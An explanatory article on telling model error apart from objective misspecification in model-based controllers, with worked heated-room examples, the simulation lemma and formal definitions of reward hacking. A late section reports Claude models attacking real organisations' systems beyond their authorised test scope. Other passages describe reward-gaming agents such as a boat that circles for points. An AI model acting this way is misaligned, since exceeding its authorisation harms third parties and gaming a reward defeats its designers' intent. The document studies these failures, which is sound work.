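# Model error and objective misspecification in model-based control

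## What do the model and the objective each do in a model-based controller?

A model-based controller chooses actions by predicting their consequences. It uses a model of the system it acts on to predict the outcome of each of many possible actions, scores those outcomes, and carries out the action with the best score. Engineers run chemical plants, drones and robot arms this way. Model-based methods are also a main branch of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with learning to act by trial and error.

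A model-based controller can fail because its model makes wrong predictions or because its objective scores outcomes wrongly. Both failures can produce the same visible result, such as a room that is too warm or a robot arm that stops in the wrong place. But fixing the predictions can leave the scoring error in place.

Control engineers call the real system being controlled the *plant*. The controller uses a *dynamics model* to predict the plant's next state from its current state and an action. Researchers usually call this model a *world model* when it is learned from rich data such as images. In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) write the plant's next state as g(x, u) and the model's prediction as f(x, u), where x is the current state and u is the action. The controller computes its actions using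 f, but g determines their effects. Model error is any difference between f and g.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical frame for all this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it by five ingredients:

- a set of states the system can be in
- a set of actions
- a transition rule, p(x′ | x, u), giving the probability of each next state x′ after action u in state x
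- a reward function, R(x, u), which attaches a number to each state and action
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

In a heated room, for example, the state is the temperature, the action is the amount of heat to deliver over the next hour, and the transition rule is the physics that determines the resulting temperature. The reward might be minus the number of degrees between the temperature and 21 °C, so it is zero at 21 °C and negative at any other temperature. Control engineers tend to speak of cost where machine learning researchers speak of reward. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward.

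"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. If a room's state is just its air temperature, this assumption holds only roughly, because warm walls keep giving off heat. To make it more accurate, the modeller would have to add the wall temperature to the state.

The aim is to find a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, that maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the task never ends.

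The definition of an MDP includes a single reward function, but it does not cover where that function came from or whether it matches what anyone wanted. Whoever writes down the MDP has already chosen the reward function, rightly or wrongly.

### Model, planner and loop

*Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues, 2017) describes an early deep-learning system in which the model and the objective are separate. The researchers collected less than four hours of data per robot by having simulated robots take random actions. They used this data to train a neural network, the dynamics model, to predict how the state would change after each action. They assumed the reward function was known and supplied it rather than learning it.

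The *planner* is the search procedure that connects the model and the objective. Theirs was simple. It generated many random action sequences, ran each one through the model to predict a sequence of states, added up the rewards, and kept the sequence with the highest total. The robot executed only the first action of that sequence, observed the state it had actually reached, and planned again from there.

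This loop is *model predictive control* (MPC), also called receding-horizon control because the period being planned moves forward with time. The controller discards most of each plan so that it can replan from new measurements. If it made one plan and followed it to the end, its prediction errors would go uncorrected. Gammelli and colleagues trace the method to chemical engineering in the 1970s, where processes changed slowly enough for the computers of the day to finish each optimisation in time.

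The model predicts the results of possible actions, and the objective ranks those predictions. Without an objective, even a perfect model would give the planner no reason to prefer one action to another. Because the two are separate, Nagabandi and colleagues could train a model once and then give the robot different goals by changing only the objective, here a reward function. One simulated four-legged robot followed waypoints that were not used to collect its training data.

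The planner can also fail, even when the model and the objective are both faultless. *Planner error* is the failure to find the action that scores best under the controller's own model and cost. Finding the exact best action sequence is hard when the dynamics and rewards are nonlinear, and Nagabandi and colleagues warned that random sampling might not be enough for longer horizons or for robots with many joints. Other planners improve an initial guess step by step and can get stuck at a plan that scores better than similar plans but worse than a very different one.

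### Three levels of objective

"The objective" can mean what people want, what they wrote down, or what the planner computes.

The *intended objective* is what the designers or users actually want. The *specified objective* is the reward, cost or goal they supplied. *Objective misspecification* is the difference between the two. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the two objectives as reward functions, r\* for the designer's preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises instead. The proxy only approximates r\*, because the preferences are complex and hard to state exactly.

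The *planning cost* is the quantity the planner minimises, and it is often a stand-in for the specified objective. This is already true in classical MPC. The specified objective may extend indefinitely, but the planner optimises over a limited number of steps, so engineers add a terminal cost to represent everything after them. Without a good terminal cost, the planner neglects what happens beyond its horizon. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes too late because the obstacle mattered only beyond that horizon.

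The three levels differ more in recent robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The intended objective might be for the robot arm to move an object to a new place. The specified objective is a photograph of the finished scene, which already differs slightly from the intended one because it also fixes where the arm rests and anything else in view. A neural network turns the photograph into a large array of numbers, called features. The planning cost is the distance between those features and the ones the world model predicts at the end of a candidate action sequence. The planner searches with the *cross-entropy method*, which samples many sequences, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and repeats. An earlier system of the same family, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), used the same kind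 of cost and search, with the standard MPC rule of executing one action and then planning again.

Distance between features need not track distance to the goal. This kind of gap between the planning cost and the specified objective is *planning-cost error*. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) measured how feature distance changed with true distance in a trained world model of a toy environment, two rooms joined by a door. Feature distance rose at short range, flattened out by about 80 units, and began to fall beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score. The planner reached goals 100 steps away in 13 of 50 trials. When Singh replaced the cost with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two scenes and left the world model unchanged, the planner succeeded in 49 of 50. The model's predictions therefore cannot account for the difference, though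 the size of the effect may well not carry over from this one small environment to others. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports similar evidence for a robot arm. Some feature distances tracked the arm's real distance from its goal only weakly, even when computed from actual observations instead of predictions.

The four errors, in terms of the heated room:

| Error | What differs | In the room |
|---|---|---|
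| Model error | Predicted and real dynamics | The model has each unit of heat adding 2 °C; it really adds 1 °C |
| Planner error | The action chosen and the one that scores best | The planner tries 0, 1 and 2 units, and 3 would score best |
| Planning-cost error | Planning cost and specified objective | The target is 21 °C, but the score stops improving above 19 °C |
| Objective misspecification | Specified and intended objective | The target is 24 °C, and people want 21 °C |

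### A wrong model and a wrong target, with numbers

Take a room that loses no heat. It is at 18 °C and the people in it want 21 °C. One unit of heating truly adds 1 °C. The controller predicts that the next temperature will be the current one plus the heat u times an assumed effect per unit, and it picks the u that makes this prediction equal the target:

u = (target − temperature) / assumed effect

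In case A, the target is right but the model wrongly assumes an effect of 2 °C per unit. In case B, the model is right but someone has set the target to 24 °C. The last column below gives the *prediction residual*, the observed next state minus the predicted one.

| Case and step | Start (°C) | Heat u | Predicted (°C) | Observed (°C) | Residual (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | 18 | 1.5 | 21 | 19.5 | −1.5 |
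| A, step 2 | 19.5 | 0.75 | 21 | 20.25 | −0.75 |
| A, step 3 | 20.25 | 0.375 | 21 | 20.625 | −0.375 |
| B, step 1 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| B, step 2 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

In case A the controller delivers half the heat the room needs, measures the temperature again, and delivers half of what remains. The distance to 21 °C halves at every step, even though the model stays wrong. In general, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − (true effect / assumed effect), so the room converges on the target as long as the assumed effect is more than half the true one. If it is less than half, each step takes the room further from the target. With an assumed effect of 0.4, the controller overshoots to 25.5 °C and then, if the device can also cool, undershoots to 14.25 °C.

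Moldenhauer and colleagues prove a far more general version for MPC with quadratic costs, showing that the plant still converges if the mismatch is small enough and the model is exact at the target. *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control* (2024) contains a related result for errors in a model's parameters. The room's model is exact at the target because it correctly predicts no change when the heater is off at 21 °C. If the room instead leaked 0.5 °C per step and the model left this out, the room would settle at 20 °C under the controller in case A, with a residual of −1 at every step.

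Case A also produces the data needed to correct the model. After one step, the controller has recorded 1.5 units of heat and a rise of 1.5 °C, so each unit of heat raises the temperature by 1 °C. A controller that made this correction would reach 21 °C on its next step.

Case B also produces a log, and it matches the model's prediction exactly: six units of heat raised the temperature by six degrees. An engineer could collect a year of such data and refit the model every night without changing its value. The number 21 appears nowhere in the record of temperatures and heat because it is a fact about the people in the room, so evidence of it has to come from them.

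Feedback reduces the effect of the wrong model in case A, but in case B it enforces the wrong target. If someone opens a window in case B and the room drops to the 21 °C that everybody wanted, the controller observes the drop, plans again, and delivers three units of heat to bring the room back to 24 °C. A better sensor or a faster loop would hold the room more firmly at 24 °C.

In practice, a residual is harder to interpret than in the room example. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a gap between prediction and observation can also come from a stale sensor reading, an outside disturbance, or a command that the machine didn't carry out as issued. Telling these apart takes further tests. The survey uses hazards to distinguish the same two kinds of failure. A planner will ignore a hazard that is missing from the cost, however good its predictions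 are. If the hazard is in the cost but the model underestimates its likelihood or severity, the plan can look equally careless, but the fault is in the prediction. Wang and colleagues separate these cases so that nobody blames an inaccurate model for a missing safety objective, or assumes that a complete objective makes the predictions accurate.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, described the problem in case B before any of these systems existed. It gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. Another example is a machine that learns to fight wars from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, Wiener argued, the machine may well win on points while sacrificing the country's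 survival. Both failures can happen even if the machine predicts everything correctly. Wiener wrote that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...". His warning was about machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene before they finish, whereas the people in the overheated room can still turn down the dial.

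## Which kind of error is it in the borderline cases?

The error in the heated-room example was easy to diagnose because the model and the target were separate numbers. Many real controllers don't separate the model and the objective so clearly. Some learn the reward from data, some score predicted states that could never occur, and some have no part that could be called "the objective".

One way to sort these cases is by the evidence that would show a component to be wrong. If an observed transition would show this, the error is in the dynamics model. If a logged reward would show it, the component is an estimate of the specified objective, and the mistake is planning-cost error. If only a judgement about what people want would show it, the mistake is objective misspecification.

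### Learned reward predictors

Nagabandi and colleagues wrote their reward function by hand, but many later systems learn one. Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined experience, has a reward predictor inside its world model. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train this predictor to assign high probability to the logged rewards. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards together with the value of a position and its own next move. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) also train the reward predictions on observed rewards. The practice is so common that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often define a world model as a transition function plus a reward predictor, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point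 out in *World Models*.

By that definition every mistake in the reward predictor is "model error", but exposing it takes different evidence from exposing a mistake in the dynamics. Suppose a game gives 10 points for a coin and the predictor expects 4. A single logged reward would reveal this planning-cost error, but no record of how the player and the coin moved could. Now suppose the predictor has learned the 10 exactly, but the designers wanted players to finish the level instead of collecting coins. The predictor is then correct, and more logged rewards will only confirm the 10. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) also separates dynamics from reward, and derives the best ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples for a system that learns both.

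During planning, the reward predictor scores predicted states, so an error in the score can come from the reward predictor, the model that predicted the state, or both. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds this error with two terms, one for the reward predictor's own inaccuracy and one for the distance between the predicted state and the true one. A reward predictor that is accurate on real states can therefore still give bad scores late in a long plan, where the predicted states may be far from the true ones. Running it on recorded states instead of predicted ones isolates its own error.

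In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a learned video model and used an image classifier to judge whether the task had succeeded. The video model sometimes showed a successful grasp where the real gripper would have failed. The classifier may well have judged those frames correctly, since they did show a held object. The frames themselves were wrong, so this is model error, even though it produced a false reward. Jiang and colleagues reduced it by refining the video model on observed transitions from 1,000 new trajectories, collected with the partly trained policy.

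### Rewards for states that cannot occur

A successful grasp is a possible state, but a flawed model can also produce states that no sequence of actions would reach. The specified objective may give no guidance about these states. Talvitie (2018) worked out what the reward for these states should be in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*.

The example is Shooter, a small video game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets near the top. Each shot subtracts 1 point from the score, a hit in the middle of a target adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. An explosion shows which kind of hit occurred. The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a 7-by-5-pixel patch of the current one. For some pixels in a target, the patch does not reach the bullet just below, so the model predicts a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

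Neither data from real screens nor the rules of the game can determine what reward the garbled screen should get, because the game never produces that screen. A reward function could assign it 0, 20 or any other number and still be correct on every screen the game can produce. Talvitie argues that 20 is the best choice for planning, because in this model the garbled screen means that a bullet has hit the bullseye. In a model with different flaws, the same screen might mean something else.

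The usual error analysis would count the garbled screen as a total loss. It adds the reward error on real states to a dynamics error, and it charges the largest possible reward whenever the model predicts a wrong state. Talvitie instead imagines running the same actions in the real environment and in the model, side by side, and comparing the rewards. Let s be the real state at step t, z the model's state at the same step, and a the action. The average error in the model's predicted return over T steps is then at most

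Σₜ₌₁ᵀ γᵗ⁻¹ E[ |R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)| ]

where R is the real reward, R̂ is the learned one, and E is the average over starting points and action sequences. Talvitie calls this sum the *hallucinated reward error*. If the real hit earns 20 and the reward model gives the garbled screen 20 as well, that step adds nothing to the sum. If the reward model gives it 0, the step adds 20 before discounting. No term measures whether z resembles s. Talvitie proves that this bound is never looser than the usual one, provided that the environment has no randomness and that the simulated actions do not depend on the states reached.

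The learning method follows from the formula. It extends an earlier algorithm, Hallucinated DAgger-MC, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose starting points, some from the current plan and some from good play.
2. From each one, run the same random actions in the real game and in the model.
3. Train the dynamics model to predict the next real screen from the model's own imagined screen.
4. Pair each imagined screen with the reward that the real game paid at that step, and train the reward model on those pairs.

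The fourth step was new. The planner then tries each action in the updated model, follows it with 50 random continuations of 20 steps, and picks the action with the best average.

Talvitie compared three reward models: a hand-written "perfect" one that checks for the correct explosions, one learned from real screens, and one learned from imagined screens paired with real rewards. Each was tested with ordinary dynamics training on real screens and with the hallucinated training in step 3. In one version of the game, the bullseyes moved from side to side, which the model could not track. Ordinary dynamics training failed badly there, and hallucinated training did much better. With either kind, the reward model learned from imagined screens gave the best results. In the version with the small patch, the "perfect" reward model failed with both kinds of dynamics training. Hallucinated training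 of both the dynamics and reward models performed about as well as planning with a perfect model.

The problem begins with model error, since an accurate model would never generate the garbled screen. But once the model is flawed, the reward it assigns to that screen can also be right or wrong, and this can be checked against the real reward logged after the same actions, without considering anyone's preferences. The experiments cover only one toy game, and the method needs an environment that the experimenter can reset to chosen states, which few factories would allow. *HaM-World* (2026) similarly trains its reward predictor on the model's own predicted next states, because those are the states the planner will score.

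### Terminal costs and value functions

Reinforcement learning systems usually learn a *value function*, the expected discounted reward from a given state onward, instead of using a terminal cost supplied by control engineers. Dreamer predicts 16 steps with its model and uses its value function to estimate the reward after that. Its discount factor is 0.997, so if reward arrives at a steady rate, about 95% of the discounted total comes after those 16 steps. A mistake in the value function can therefore easily outweigh everything the model predicts step by step.

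When MuZero rates a board-game position wrongly, the mistake is planning-cost error. In these games, MuZero receives a reward only at the end, based on whether it wins, draws or loses. If it rates certain positions as even and then loses from them nine times in ten, the results alone show that the ratings are wrong.

The cause may still lie in the dynamics, because a forecast of future rewards depends on what will happen as well as on what it is worth. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) studied algorithms that learn values from both real and simulated experience. It found evidence that adjusting a real state's value towards that of a simulated state can mislead the controller. Changing the policy can also cause problems. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model evaluates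 unseen policies poorly. The rewards used to correct a value function therefore need to come from long runs of the policy it is meant to evaluate.

### Variables the model leaves out

Suppose the heater also dries the air, the people in the room mind, and the dynamics model contains only temperature. The diagnosis depends on what the engineer specified. If the objective includes a humidity limit, the controller lacks a prediction of humidity, which the engineer can add using a log of humidity readings. If instead the model predicts humidity but the cost ignores it, the controller will dry out the room even though it predicts the dryness. The cost then needs a penalty for dryness, and only the people in the room can decide how much dryness they would accept for an extra degree. If both the prediction and the penalty are missing, installing a humidity sensor will not by itself change the controller's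 actions.

Prediction residuals may not reveal the problem. Leaving the wall temperature out of the model in the previous section caused errors in its predictions of air temperature. But humidity has little effect on air temperature, so the model could keep predicting temperature very well while the air dried out.

In some learned systems, omitting a penalty from the reward can cause the model to omit the variable that the penalty would depend on. Schrittwieser and colleagues require MuZero's internal state only to support predictions of reward, value and the next move, not to reconstruct the screen or match the true state of the game. Training therefore does not push it to keep a variable that the reward ignores. Anyone who later adds a penalty on that variable may have to retrain the model too, whereas Nagabandi and colleagues could change the reward without retraining theirs. Dreamer also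 trains its internal state to reconstruct its inputs, which should preserve more of what the reward leaves out.

### Corrupted sensors

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats both side effects and sensor malfunctions as cases where the reward an agent observes differs from the true one. The framework comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues write the observed reward in state s as Cₛ(Ṙ(s)), where Ṙ is the true reward and Cₛ is the faulty channel's effect on it. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out in the shower and then gives the highest possible reading.

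They prove that observed rewards alone cannot expose this kind of fault. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that any true reward function and any corruption are possible. Every world then has a mirror world where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption undoes the flip. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way, but whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. So the worst-case regret of any policy, meaning the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst policy available. The robot would have equally good grounds to suspect the reward it observes in the shower and the reward for baking cakes.

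Ordinary noise is far less troublesome than the shower, which produces the same false reading every time. Timor and colleagues show that reward errors that average out to zero leave one standard method of policy learning unbiased, and more simulated runs reduce the extra variance.

Correcting a faulty measurement requires information from another source. If a room's thermometer hangs in a sunny window and reads 3 °C too high, the controller holds the reading at 21 °C and the room at 18 °C, and its predictions of the reading are correct. A second thermometer would reveal the fault without any discussion of comfort. This is planning-cost error if the engineer specified the room's temperature and used the reading as a stand-in. It is objective misspecification if the engineer specified the reading itself, because the controller then did exactly what the specification required.

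Everitt and colleagues do not make that distinction. Their framework also covers a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. No sensor was faulty, and a second scoreboard would have shown the same score. The behaviour counts as a failure only because the designers wanted the boat to race.

### Objectives written in the model's vocabulary

Suppose the engineers improve the room model by replacing its one temperature variable with two, one for the air and one for the walls. The predictions are better and nobody's wishes have changed, but the written target is still "temperature = 21", which no longer specifies a definite state.

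de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of states and objects in terms of which a model describes the world. The worked example is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. Its old model divides the corridor into four locations, and it then learns that there are five. De Blanc's method searches for a translation between the two sets of locations, in both directions, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The best result of ten searches matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle location about equally between the two old middle ones. The translated goal gave full value to the right end and none to anywhere else, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

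A goal that isn't translated when the model's variables change produces planning-cost error, much of which can be corrected from observations alone. Old records would show that the room's single temperature variable had followed the air temperature, so the goal should be translated as an air temperature of 21 °C. People sitting beside a cold wall would have to be asked whether they'd prefer a target that combines air and wall temperature.

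Learned models make the problem worse. MuZero's internal states have no assigned meaning, so a penalty written on one of its internal numbers would presumably apply to something else after retraining from scratch. RoboJEPA avoids this by keeping the goal as a photograph, which a retrained network can encode again. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly proposes describing the objects that matter, then matching the description to whatever the learned model contains. An objective written directly in sensor readings would not need translating, but de Blanc rejects that option because a reading is only a proxy for the world and the agent may tamper with it, which is the problem with the robot in the shower.

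| Case | Verdict | Data that would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor wrong on real states | Planning-cost error | Logged rewards |
| Reward on an impossible state | Model error, which then causes planning-cost error | Imagined states paired with real rewards after the same actions |
| Wrong terminal cost or value function | Planning-cost error, sometimes caused by model error | Rewards from long runs of the relevant policy |
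| Side effect on a missing variable | Missing prediction, missing penalty or both | Measurements of the variable, and people's judgement of how much it matters |
| Corrupted reward sensor | Planning-cost error if the reading was a stand-in, misspecification if it was the stated goal | An independent measurement |
| Variable that changes meaning | Planning-cost error | The same observations run through both models, and people's judgement where the old variable splits |

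### Agents with no separate model and cost

A language-model agent chooses actions, such as running commands on a computer, by generating text. One neural network produces its predictions, its statements of purpose and its actions, so an engineer cannot test the dynamics model separately. The engineer can still change what the agent is told and observe whether its actions change.

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The company's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks largely to a mistaken belief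 that the targets were part of the simulation, which would make them something like model error. The September assessment withdrew this diagnosis and blamed biased reasoning about the surroundings and reckless pursuit of the task.

Part of the evidence came from replaying the incidents with edited information. At one decision point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. A mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation if correcting the stated belief leaves the behaviour unchanged. Belief still mattered, because an unambiguous notice that the target was on the public internet stopped the original line of attack in every replay. A reminder of which systems were in scope, which is closer to a correction of the objective,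 stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action and 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The mix of errors differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, and it attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. When the researchers inserted a statement that the target was real into an internal research model's reasoning, the model stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5% of replays without the statement. These replays are imperfect copies of the original situations, and a model's stated beliefs may not be the ones that drive its actions.

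The task also seems to have affected how the models read the evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. In the heated room, changing the target from 21 °C to 24 °C does not change the predicted warmth from a unit of heat. In an agent like Mythos 5, however, pursuing a goal can distort the predictions, so an error that looks like a false belief may need a correction to the objective as well.

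## How much can each kind of error cost?

When a controller keeps its model and its reward separate, we can calculate how much harm an error in either one can do. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 every hour, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it never breaks down, its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the controller predicts this total but is slightly wrong about either the reward or the dynamics. If the machine really earns 0.99 an hour, the true total is 9.9 and the prediction is off by 0.1. If it earns 1 an hour but has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each hour, the true total is about 9.17 and the prediction is off by about 0.83. Both mistakes are errors of 0.01, but the one in the dynamics makes the prediction about eight times as inaccurate.

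### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* puts a general limit on such misjudgements. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the first version for an algorithm that learns a model of an unknown MDP while acting in it. They assumed that every reward and individual transition probability was accurate to within a small margin. Later researchers restated the lemma in terms of the distance between whole distributions.

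Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let e be the largest error in the reward for any state and action. Let d be the largest *total variation distance* between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, meaning the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. In the machine example d is 0.01, because the model gives "still running" 1% of probability that belongs to "broken". Then, for any fixed policy and any starting state,

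|V − V̂| ≤ e/(1 − γ) + γd/(1 − γ)²

where V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value according to the model.

The usual proof, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, reproduce, starts from the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state. Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The gap has three parts:

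1. The immediate rewards differ by at most e.
2. The model misplaces at most d of the probability of the next state. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so this changes the average by at most d/(1 − γ), or γd/(1 − γ) after discounting.
3. The model's values for the next states are themselves wrong by at most D, which adds γD after discounting.

So D ≤ e + γd/(1 − γ) + γD. Moving γD to the left side and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

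With γ = 0.9 and e = d = 0.01, the reward term is 0.1 and the dynamics term is 0.9, out of a largest possible value of 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same e and d, the terms are 1 and 99. Their sum equals the largest possible value, now 100, so the lemma no longer rules anything out.

The dynamics term has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because dynamics errors compound. Both kinds of error can recur at every step, but a reward error affects only that step's reward, while a transition error can put the system in the wrong state for all the steps that follow. The worst case therefore occurs only when errors have lasting consequences, as with the breakdown. In case A of the heated room, the consequences faded because the controller measured the shortfall after each step and made up half of it with the next burst of heat.

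Lobel and Parr show that the standard proof overcounts this compounding. It lets the model misplace a fresh share d of the probability at every step, even when the total passes 100%, but a machine that has broken down cannot break down again. They instead track how much probability the model and the real system still share. After t steps this is at least (1 − d)ᵗ. With d = 0.01 it is still 37% after 100 steps, when simple addition would leave nothing. Their bound is

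|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − d))

For the same errors, this bound is 0.92 instead of 1 at γ = 0.9, and about 50 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99. It cannot be tightened, because a machine with both faults described above reaches it exactly.

These limits apply to the value of one fixed policy, whereas a planner uses the model to choose between policies. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's value can be lower than the best policy's by at most twice the bound, which is about 1.8 in the example with γ = 0.9. The factor of two arises because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one, each by up to the bound.

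### Why a wrong objective is harder to bound

The lemma treats e and d as known, small numbers. This is reasonable in Kearns and Singh's setting, because the agent observes both a reward and a next state on every visit. Their algorithm counts a state as "known" once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate both accurately. Halving the permitted error in value multiplies the number of visits their proof requires by 16. Because the algorithm has no good estimates for the other states, it replaces them all with a single state that gives no reward and that the agent cannot leave. Data therefore limit even the dynamics error only in states the agent has visited.

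The rewards in that log are the specified ones. To judge how much a policy is worth to the people it serves, we need e to be the difference between the controller's reward and the *intended* reward, and the log contains no measurements of that difference, as in case B of the heated room. Suppose the people in that room would give a reward of 1 for any hour within a degree of 21 °C and 0 for any other, but someone has specified the same rule around 24 °C. Then e is 1, the largest possible error, and the lemma allows a misjudgement of 10 out of 10.

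An objective can be badly wrong in some states even if it looks sensible in ordinary ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward was shorter total commuting time, and the specified reward was higher average speed. The two were correlated when the autonomous cars drove much as people do, but the correlation broke down once the researchers optimised for speed. They report that in many realistic cases the specified and true rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when indefinitely optimising an incomplete objective drives the value of the true objective arbitrarily low.

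*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* estimates how much information a designer would have to supply to prevent a very bad result. The agent in its analysis knows the true environment, so there is no model error at all, and it maximises a fixed reward r̂ for outcomes. The paper sets a safety threshold no higher than the value of the best policy chosen in complete ignorance. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless by this standard, but safe. For the agent to stay above the threshold, and under the theorem's conditions, the number of bits that r̂ contains about the designer's true preferences must be at least

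K/p

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome, taking the outcome for which this average is highest. K is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. K is divided by p because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify roughly 1/p safe ones as a contingency plan. If K is 4 bits and p is one in a million, r̂ needs at least 4 million bits. The paper suggests that for a software-writing agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

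The theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. An extended version allows similar outcomes to share a reward, but still assumes that rewards are independent between groups. Real preferences are surely more regular than that, so the bound may well overstate the information needed.

### Policies in the wrong order

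A controller with inaccurate value estimates can still choose well. If its model overrates every policy by 2 points, the best policy still ranks first. Another way to assess errors is therefore to check whether they change the ranking of policies, regardless of their size.

*Reward hacking* usually means behaviour that scores well on the specified objective and badly on the intended one. *Model exploitation* means choosing behaviour that scores well only because the dynamics model is wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of reward hacking based on order, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, gave a matching one for model exploitation. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the value of a policy π calculated in two different ways. There is an *inversion* if two of the available policies,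 π and π′, satisfy

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

If the two calculations use the same dynamics and different rewards, the rewards are *hackable*. If they use the same reward and different dynamics, the models are *exploitable*.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the specified reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The owner would rank them the other way round, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. If the specified reward omits only the kitchen, it gives equal value to some sets of rooms that the owner would rank differently, but it doesn't reverse the owner's preference between any two of the eight possible sets.

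This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. When the objective omits the kitchen, cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning nothing both score 0. A policy that cleans the attic with 10% probability and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.1, so it ranks above cleaning the kitchen, even though it is worth only 0.1 to the owner and a clean kitchen is worth 1.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that two ways of calculating value always produce an inversion unless they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem requires the set of available policies to contain an *open set*, which means that around at least one policy, the set includes every policy that small enough changes to the action probabilities can produce. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the same result for rewards, and the new theorem covers transition models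 too. Restricting the controller to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic, does not prevent inversions, because the set of all such policies contains an open set in both cases.

The reason is easiest to see on a map where each point is a policy, with its action probabilities as coordinates, and the height of the ground is the policy's value. The two calculations give two landscapes over this map, and the gradient at each point of a landscape gives the direction of steepest ascent. If the two gradients at a point have different directions, some direction leads uphill on one landscape and downhill on the other. Small steps forwards and backwards along that line then lead to two policies, and the one with the higher value on one landscape has the lower value on the other.

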